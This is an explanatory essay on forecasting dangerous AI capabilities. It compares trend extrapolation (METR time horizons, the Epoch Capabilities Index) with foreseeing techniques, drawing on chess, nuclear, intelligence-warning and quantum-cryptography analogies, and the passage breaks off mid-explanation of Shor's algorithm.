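# Which kind of predictability gives usable warning time before dangerous AI capabilities

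## Two ways to see a capability coming, and what makes a warning usable

AI systems gain new abilities as developers make them larger and train them better. Some of those abilities would be dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on a large scale. Governments and AI companies would like to predict such abilities before they exist, because many protective measures take a long time to prepare. There are two main ways to do this, and computer chess provides a clear example of each.

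Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described how a machine could play a good game. Perfect play was impractical because a machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move. Shannon proposed that the machine look only a few moves ahead and give each resulting position a rough score, counting a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for factors such as freedom of movement. It would then choose the move that led to the best score if the opponent always made the most damaging reply. Shannon gave reasons for believing the approach "fundamentally sound", but they could not be used to work out the year in which such a machine would beat the world champion.

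Now imagine someone who has never heard of Shannon's method but keeps a record of how well chess machines do. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, plotted their ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700, the strength of a world champion, in 1997. If we treat the rise as perfectly even, which tidies it somewhat, it comes to about 46 points a year. In 1977 our record-keeper would have seen a rating near 1,770, laid a ruler along the points and put championship strength about twenty years off. The ruler works without any idea of what pushes the ratings up. (Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and, especially, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.)

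Shannon's kind of prediction is *technique foresight*, which means expecting, for stated reasons, that a particular method will work and matter, with or without a date. The record-keeper's kind is *trend extrapolation*, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading off when it will reach a given level. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, calls trend extrapolation "first-order forecasting" and gives a typical input: the computation used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. The chapter leaves spotting new technical approaches to expert judgment. A forecaster can also combine the two kinds by arguing that a known method will start to work when computers reach a certain speed and then extending the trend in speed.

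### When a warning is usable

A warning has to be about something definite. In AI policy this is usually a *capability threshold*, a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. Holden Karnofsky calls these levels tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). One of his six candidates is the ability to guide someone without expert training through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

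Ordinary tests measure abilities below a threshold like that. Karnofsky observed that most evaluations at the time used tasks, such as answering questions about weapons, that were much easier than what a catastrophe would require. He suggested designing tests around a "limit eval", the hardest practical test. For example, the AI might have to coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Even a model that passed might lack the real-world ability. So extrapolating test scores can help estimate when a model will reach a given score, but estimating when it will become dangerous takes a further argument.

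*Warning time* is the time between a signal good enough to act on and the moment the dangerous capability exists. *Response time* is the time needed to put a given safeguard, security upgrade or law in place. A warning is usable if

warning time > response time,

and the answer can differ from one measure to the next. Suppose a company learns in January that its models will probably cross a threshold in twelve months. A software safeguard that takes six months to build will be ready with six months to spare. A security programme to stop a capable state from stealing the model takes, let us say, thirty-six months, and it will arrive two years late. The warning is the same in both cases, with the same date and the same accuracy. It is usable for the safeguard and useless for the security programme, unless somebody started that programme two years earlier on weaker evidence or can hold the capability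 back. Karnofsky's proposal includes holding it back: he would have developers commit to delaying deployment or development if the protections are not ready.

Making a decision also uses up part of the twelve months. *The Warning Renaissance* (Johnathan Proctor, 2024), a study of how US intelligence agencies think about warning, includes the principle that decision-makers need time both to make a decision and to carry it out. If the company in the example spends seven months arguing about whether the forecast is right, the six-month safeguard will be a month late too.

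The definition of warning time depends on the phrase "good enough to act on", which is hard to apply. Proctor recalls the rule of Reginald Jones, a British pioneer of technical intelligence in the Second World War, that intelligence must "bark at the right time". If a warning comes too early, the threat may never appear, and repeated false alarms make people less responsive. Waiting for better evidence leaves less time to act. The right moment depends on how much time and money the response takes. Karnofsky points out that quick, cheap measures can be introduced as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible. Strong protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may take years of planning, and few companies will start on it because of a hunch. The measures with the longest response times will therefore often get the shortest warning times, since the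 evidence that would justify them comes late.

Military planners have made this calculation for a century. In a speech published by the Australian Army (2026), the country's Chief of Army recalled Britain's Ten Year Rule, adopted in 1919, under which the Cabinet assumed it would have ten years' warning of a major war. Defence cuts followed. The government dropped the rule in 1932, but the forces were still badly underprepared when war came in 1939, because rebuilding them was far harder than shrinking them. If we take 1932 as the signal, Britain needed more than the seven years of warning it had.

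Australia later built its own defence planning on a similar assumption. *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) describes how the country kept a core force that it would expand when intelligence showed its circumstances getting worse. Planners expected ten years' notice because no country in the region had the ships and aircraft for a serious assault, none could acquire them in secret, and learning to use them well would take many years. The length of the warning thus depended on how slow and visible an attacker's preparations would be, which Australian planners could do little to influence. The government dropped the ten-year assumption in 2020, after a stronger military power had emerged in the wider region.

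### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence analysts have long divided warnings into two types, which raises the question of whether technique foresight and trend extrapolation are the same two under other names. Jack Davis defines both types in *Strategic Warning* (2003), written for the CIA's centre for the study of analysis. Tactical warning concerns a specific incident and is meant to establish when, where and how an adversary will strike. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a threat, comes well before there are signs of any particular attack, and guides general preparedness. Davis compares strategic warning to the position of a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still fit better locks and outdoor lights.

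Strategic warning can fail even when analysts do their part. On Davis's reading of the public record, US officials received and believed strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the country before 11 September 2001, but did not take protective measures to match. The warning time may well have been long enough for some such measures, but nobody started them. Dibb and Brabin-Smith cite the political scientist Richard Betts, who argues more generally that someone nearly always gives a warning, and that surprise comes mainly from leaders who disbelieve it or react too slowly.

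Writers agree less on these terms than Davis suggests. Proctor found that the distinction between strategic and tactical warning dominates the literature, but that its definitions contradict each other. Some writers separate the two by time, and one pair he cites puts strategic warning at six months to two years ahead. Others separate them by who receives the warning or how specific it is. For some, tactical warning begins only when an attack is imminent or the missiles are already in the air. Proctor would phase out both terms.

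Davis's definitions only partly fit AI prediction. Technique foresight resembles strategic warning because it comes early and often has no date. But someone with Shannon's kind of knowledge can also say a good deal about *how* the capability will come about, which Davis counts as tactical warning. Trend extrapolation supplies the "when", which Davis also counts as tactical, but it may do so years before anything is imminent, and it can leave out the "how". Copple, interviewed for the US Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, draws a distinction that fits better. An ambiguous warning means knowing that something is coming without being sure what or when. An unambiguous one means knowing what, when and how, which Copple calls "a really high bar". By that standard, both kinds of AI prediction are usually ambiguous, though they lack different information.

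AI forecasters have a simpler job than military analysts in one respect. Military analysts have to judge an enemy's intentions as well as its strength, and intentions can change quickly. Proctor quotes the strategist Michael Handel's advice to plan around what the enemy can do. A capability threshold follows that advice by definition, since it describes what a model can do, whoever uses it.

### Foreseen or unforeseen, smooth or sudden

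Techniques that people saw coming have arrived both gradually and with a jump, and so have techniques that nobody saw coming. Many of the relevant measurements come from the research group AI Impacts, whose results Katja Grace summarised in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group looked at 38 technological trends and measured each jump, or *discontinuity*, as a number of years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been improving by 2 units a year and then rose by 60 at once, the discontinuity would be about thirty years. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century. These results don't show how common such jumps are in general, because the group picked trends in which people suspected there were some.

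Progress in computer chess was foreseen and smooth. Shannon described the method in 1950, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) reports that the best program's rating never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The one jump that stands out, four years' worth in 2008, coincided with a strong new program and faster computers in the tests.

At least one person foresaw nuclear weapons, but they still brought a sudden jump in explosive power. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* reproduces the physicist Leo Szilard's account of realising, as he crossed a London street in 1933, that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He did not yet see how to find such an element or which experiments to run. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, he suspected beryllium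 and found little support for a research effort. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that such bombs might soon be possible. Over roughly a thousand years, the explosive power of a given weight of material had risen from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons, built in 1945, only twelve years after Szilard's idea, were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts at about 7,000 years of progress in one step. Extrapolating from the earlier trend would not have predicted this. Grace lists "late understanding" among the features that might explain the jump: by the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, building them was already worth an enormous effort.

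High-temperature superconductors were unforeseen and sudden. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and the record for that temperature had risen gradually since 1911. Physicists understood the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, a surprising class of material for a superconductor, worked at up to around 30 kelvin. The following year a related compound passed 90. Anyone following the field closely therefore had a year's warning between the surprising material and the jump in temperature.

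Penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered by accident in 1928, was an unforeseen technique with smooth results. AI Impacts expected to find a jump in the figures for syphilis, one of the main diseases penicillin was first used to treat, but found none. US syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in broad use. The previous drug was much more unpleasant, but it already worked about as well on patients who took it.

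A fifth case shows that "sudden" depends partly on which curve one is watching. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the minimum time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. On a chart of transatlantic weapon speeds this is a huge jump. Yet an unpowered missile has to fly extremely fast in order to go that far at all, and rockets had been improving faster than aircraft. Grace argues that someone watching the rocket trend could have predicted the jump: once rockets had the range to cross an ocean, the speed record was bound to leap. Here trend extrapolation could have foretold a discontinuity. (Part of the dispute over how suddenly superhuman AI will arrive is about what "continuous" should mean.)

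Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a change in the rate of progress, but marked this as a quick observation that needs checking. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this holds up, a forecaster who has just been surprised by a jump should distrust the old rate of progress as well as the old level.

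### What an AI forecaster measures

AI forecasts often refer to two quantities of computation. *Training computation* is the arithmetic used to make a model, which the developer pays for before anyone uses the model. *Inference computation* is the arithmetic the finished model performs each time it answers. For years, developers improved language models largely by spending more on training. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, so its users can often get better answers by paying for more inference.

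AI progress comes partly from more computation and partly from algorithms that get more out of the same amount. *Effective compute* combines the two by adjusting training computation for better algorithms. Suppose a developer uses four times as much training computation as for its last model, and has also found a method that reaches the same performance with half the computation. The new model has eight times the effective compute of the old one. A company can test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor. But this measure counts only training computation, so it doesn't change when users let a reasoning model think for twice as long, even if the answers get better.

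## The case for relying on measured trends

Forecasters who rely on trends avoid this gap by measuring what finished models can do. Longer training, better algorithms and more thinking time all show up in a model's test results, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which of them produced a gain.

Forecasters who rely on measured trends also don't need to guess which technique comes next. In their view, AI progress is the sum of many separate advances, most of them small. Nobody can predict each one, but the total can still rise at a steady rate, much as an insurer can estimate next year's fire claims without knowing whose house will burn. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found some support for this when they predicted leading models' test scores, first from training computation and then from release date. Release date gave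 smaller errors in two of three comparisons, perhaps because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation.

Knowing about a technique can even make a forecast worse. In 2025 companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. The expansion went ahead, as did several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

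A trend also gives a date for reaching a threshold, which planners can compare with a safeguard's response time. It implies values for the next few models too, so forecasters may discover a bad extrapolation within months. Someone who foresees a technique without a date may wait decades to find out whether the forecast was right. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call the best-known of these trends "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation", though they add that it has flaws.

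Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) are poorly suited to long-range forecasting. Models soon score close to 100% on them, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of models in 2035 because tests hard enough to challenge those models don't exist yet. Long-range forecasts need a scale that still applies when one test replaces another.

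### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. One three-second task was to pick out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, with the goal of making it thirty times faster.

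METR first timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts for each task. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and METR counted each run as a success or a failure.

The next step is to fit a curve for each model, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

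chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's results. The formula gives 0.8 when t is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so that is the 80% horizon. For example, a model with h = 5 hours and β = 0.86 has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, a 50% chance on a five-hour task and a 20% chance on a twenty-five-hour task. The fivefold gap between its 80% and 50% horizons is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

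A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish them much faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the model may do much better on some than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

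METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

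*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the task set to 228 tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The fitted doubling time was 196.5 days for the whole series, 130.8 for models released since 2023 and 88.6 for those released since 2024. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

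METR is more confident in the slope of the trend line than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in how hard they are for AI. If the set contains many that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up but keeps its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the trend by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but data were not available to test this.

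The exponential shape of the trend has held up fairly well. METR found that steady doubling fit the data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth, and Kwa and colleagues found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, fitted without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use. The trends there were also exponential, but the time horizons were very different. The doubling time can also depend on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, Kwa and colleagues got about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easiest problems.

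### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A *capabilities index* is a single score that combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 of them, and needs no human completion times. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model as capable as the benchmark is difficult should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the role of α with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

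A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the scores, so nobody has to set the difficulties by hand. This works because many models have taken several of the same tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and the slope α is 0.1 for both. The hard test must then be about 20 points more difficult. If a new model scores 50% on the hard test, it must be about 20 points more capable than the old one, even though it never took the easy test. The same scale can therefore still measure progress after the early benchmarks have become too easy for new models.

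Epoch AI sets the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so an eightfold longer horizon would be about 15 points. Steady progress is a straight line on this scale, so a forecaster can estimate the years until a target score by dividing the remaining points by the points gained per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, makes simple forecasts from scores tracked over time and uses them to look for sudden accelerations.

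### From a curve to a date

With a time horizon, the forecaster counts how many doublings remain:

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current level)

Going from 5 hours to 40 hours takes three doublings. At 210 days per doubling, about the historical rate, that is 630 days. This is enough time for the six-month safeguard in the earlier example but not for the three-year security programme.

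An error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings still to come. If the true figure is 10 days shorter, the threshold arrives 30 days earlier after three doublings and 100 days earlier after ten. An error in the threshold shifts the date by a fixed amount instead. If danger begins at 80 hours rather than 40, that adds one doubling, however far away the threshold was to begin with. METR's own fits show how much this matters:

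| Doubling time | From 5 to 40 hours | From 5 to 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical rate) | 630 days | 840 days |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 392 days | 523 days |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 266 days | 354 days |

A measure that takes a year to prepare is ready months early in the top row. In the middle row it is ready less than a month early if the threshold is 40 hours, and in the bottom row it is late for both thresholds.

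The formula uses only the ratio of the threshold to the current level, so an error that doubles both cancels out. This helps if the forecaster defines the threshold on METR's own tasks. If the threshold describes real-world work, the error affects only the current level, and being wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves the date by about 250 days at the historical rate.

Kwa and colleagues used the trend to estimate when models would complete software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. If we start from o3's 110 minutes, the formula gives six and a half doublings and a date around the end of 2028. Their central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because they extended the fitted line and o3 lay above it. Their 80% interval was about two years wide but covered only the noise in the data. They attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and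 to differences between test tasks and real ones.

Forecasters who use a capabilities index have the same difficulty with thresholds. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities and marks the levels of various groups of people on each. On the ability it labels fluid intelligence, a straight-line trend passes the top human groups in 2027 and 2028. But in four of ten runs, the fitting procedure placed the human groups at slightly different levels, which moved the dates by a few months to years.

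### Predicting from earlier models and small samples

Researchers can test this kind of forecasting by hiding the later results. Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting their methods to all the earlier groups. The best methods used a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a particular benchmark from general ability.

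For the leading models, the typical error (the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses) was 8.2 percentage points when general ability was measured by other benchmarks. It was 9.5 points when ability was measured by a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and 12.5 points when the score was predicted directly from the date. These are respectable results, but some of the test periods were only two months long, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts years ahead.

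The same researchers then forecast three benchmarks on which models act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. Their best guess was that models would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, in December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use for planning. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate depended heavily on the set-up, meaning the software and prompts around the model. The forecast score reached 90% around March 2026 with the best public set-ups, but not until January 2028 with a simple one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one, so even measurements of current capability depend partly on how much effort testers make.

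Small samples can also give warning about a model that already exists. A company may test a few thousand requests before release, but users will then send billions, so a very rare failure will appear only after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability, however tiny, that each test request will produce the unwanted behaviour. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they include more requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100-million chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million will have a one-in-100,000 chance. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grew predictably, and that they could forecast behaviours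 such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Such a forecast gives the company only the time between testing and heavy use to respond, which may be enough to add a filter or delay the release.

### What the case assumes

Every date in these examples depends on the slope staying constant. It has been steeper since 2024, and forecasters disagree about what comes next. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 figures, forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward in November because AI seemed to be speeding up AI research. A changing slope causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts. If each doubling took a tenth less time than the one before, starting at 210 days, three doublings would take 569 days instead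 of 630, but ten would take 1,368 instead of 2,100.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Other things being equal, a forecaster who measured the trend while models were in that easier range would have expected the later doublings too soon.

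Trend extrapolation also needs a supply of tasks that the best models still fail. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that took eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a threshold of 40 hours and a 210-day doubling time, the formula gives a year of warning at the central estimate and twenty months at the low end, but at the high end the model has already passed the threshold. The longer tasks in the November update were meant to ease this problem, yet Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still concluded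 that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Comparing METR's measure with Epoch's is only a partial check on either. *General capability*, an essay on the lack of a proper unit for AI ability, argues that researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, so both measures could share the same distortion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that test questions leak into training data and that developers may optimise for the tests themselves.

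The hardest assumption to defend is that the forecaster knows which level of capability matters. Kwa and colleagues chose a task length of one month partly because they couldn't rule out that an AI at that level could cause catastrophic harm, and because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. Those are good reasons to watch that level, but they don't show that danger begins there. A threshold such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon has no obvious length in hours.

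Even for software, the measured length of a task depends on who is timed. On METR's internal coding problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, a difference of two to four doublings. The tests also favour work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

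Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at an 80% success rate, the time horizons inferred from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half if each doubling takes 3.6 months and nearly three years at the historical rate. Naam also found that the horizon inside OpenAI was growing more slowly than the extrapolations implied, which would make the delay longer.

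Forecasters sometimes move the threshold after seeing a new model. In early 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the threshold at which he thought an AI could replace a company's software engineers, from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. By the formula, lowering the threshold alone moves the date about six months earlier.

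## The case for foreseeing the technique

Kokotajlo could revise his forecast because AI already did part of a software engineer's job, so its performance could be measured. When no model can do a task, every past score is zero, and extrapolating from those scores predicts more zeros. Warning of such a capability has to come from reasoning about the methods that might produce it.

Knowing the method also helps people know what to prepare. With *continual learning*, for example, a model keeps learning from its work after release. Companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the results remain informative because the weights don't change afterward. A model that kept learning might be unable to help with a cyberattack in March but able to by June. Someone who expects continual learning can start designing tests of how much a model learns in a month of practice,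 rules for retesting models already in use, and ways to return a model to an earlier state. A forecaster with only a curve of past scores would have no reason to do any of this, even if the curve gave the right date.

### How people foresee a technique

One way to foresee a technique is to look for the bottleneck by listing everything a task requires and crossing off what already exists. Szilard, for example, knew which property an element needed for a chain reaction years before anyone found an element that had it. But the list may be incomplete, in which case finding the missing piece achieves less than people hoped.

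A method that works in one field may also work in a related one. Reinforcement learning had produced superhuman Go programs well before developers used it to train reasoning models. The rules of Go determine who has won, so anyone hoping to borrow the method had to look for other tasks with such a clear reward.

Forecasters can also watch where well-informed people put their money and effort. In 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was planning to adopt codes that resist quantum computers. Schneier (2015), in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, withdrew his earlier prediction that practical machines were 30 to 40 years away, because the agency was behaving as though they would arrive much sooner. A lack of published research can also be informative. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, relays a warning from the computer scientist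 Scott Aaronson, who drew a parallel with the way nuclear fission research stopped being published between 1939 and 1940.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Erdil (2025) applies the bottleneck method to AI as a whole in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI essay. He begins with forecasters who wrongly assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI of their day. In a 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. Deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks without anyone understanding their internal computations. Later writers described AI as a machine for making predictions, which fit the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the chatbots and image generators that followed. A 2016 magazine table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

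Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate starts from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect. It assumes that 23% of those would be profitable to automate, or 4.6% of all tasks, and that costs on these would fall by about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. But the 20% describes what AI could do when the researchers counted, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks outside it.

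For those tasks, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which proves that a system with certain resources can do them. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 30 after about a billion seconds, so learning to be an adult takes some 10^24 operations. The largest AI training runs had passed that about two years before he wrote. Developers also had enough data for most tasks, but they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

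Evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find that algorithm, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. He assumes that AI researchers are equally likely to find such an algorithm during each tenfold increase in the total computation they have used, up to that limit. If they have used 10^30 operations so far, fifteen tenfold increases remain. He expects three of them by 2030, which gives a chance of 3/15, or 20%. Halving that to allow for errors in the model leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

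The main reply to Erdil starts from his own concession that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. Those include the software tasks in METR's time horizon and much of what the Epoch Capabilities Index measures. The forecasters he criticises mostly extrapolated a description of what AI was good at, whereas METR fitted a straight line to measurements, and that line runs from GPT-2 to o3 through several changes in how developers train models. Erdil's calculation is also limited as a way of foreseeing the technique. It estimates the odds that somebody will find the missing algorithm but doesn't describe the algorithm, so a safety team couldn't use it to decide which tests to build.

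### A design with no trend behind it

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for brain-like AI, described a candidate technique, the learning algorithm used by the human brain. People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other kind of mind. Byrnes does not expect large language models ever to do this, but some learning algorithm can, because human brains do. He thinks the ability comes mostly from the cortex, which repeats roughly the same small circuit about 100 million times. Nobody knows how the circuit works, but its design must be fairly compact, because it fits into a genome of some 25,000 genes that also encodes the rest of the body.

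Byrnes argues that AI of this kind would go from obscure to superhuman very abruptly. Language models became useful early because they learned by imitating human text. A brain-like AI would have to work things out from scratch, and until it was quite good at this, language models would beat it at everything people cared about. It would therefore attract little funding and have no impressive scores to plot. By the time it did something that language models couldn't, its developers would have finished most of the hard work. Byrnes guesses that it would then need 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, which might take two years or happen within a single training run. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would provide roughly enough computation to train it, so a government that monitored large data centres could miss it. He puts this design "probably 5 to 25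 years" away and admits that nobody knows.

The rate at which language-model algorithms improve may not help predict progress in brain-like AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) examines three estimates of that rate, which agree that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Byrnes doubts the usual interpretation of these figures. To the extent that it is right, he attributes the improvement to features of language models that a brain-like AI wouldn't share, especially their dependence on huge amounts of data and computation.

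The main reply, from ryan_greenblatt, is that researchers would have an inefficient version of the new design before an efficient one, and they could combine it with language models or run it on an enormous cluster. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. From the record of Go programs, he estimates that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If computation grew 4.2-fold a year, the rate CeSIA gives for leading models, that increase would take about two and a half to four years. But a developer who could use a data centre built for language models would reach that level much sooner.

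Others debated whether a partial copy of a brain algorithm would be useful. Evolution works in small steps that each have to help, so a partial copy should do something. But someone copying a finished steam engine one part at a time may have nothing that runs until they add the last part. Byrnes accepts that weaker versions would exist but denies that they would do anything language models couldn't.

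The main disagreement is over whether a brain-like AI would beat language models at something measurable a year or more before it became dangerous. If it would, ordinary test scores would give some warning; otherwise, only people who had already studied the design would have any. There is little direct evidence either way. Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids like search engines, which looks less likely now that the best ones complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. But their progress doesn't show how fast a different design would improve.

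### Preparing for quantum code-breaking

Cryptographers have been preparing for decades for a technique they foresaw. Much of the internet's security depends on RSA, which is safe as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could do this efficiently. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, you can choose a number such as 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in a pattern of length four. The remainder halfway through the pattern is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Some starting numbers fail, in which case you try another. For a number hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer cannot find the length of the pattern in any reasonable time, but a large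 quantum computer could.

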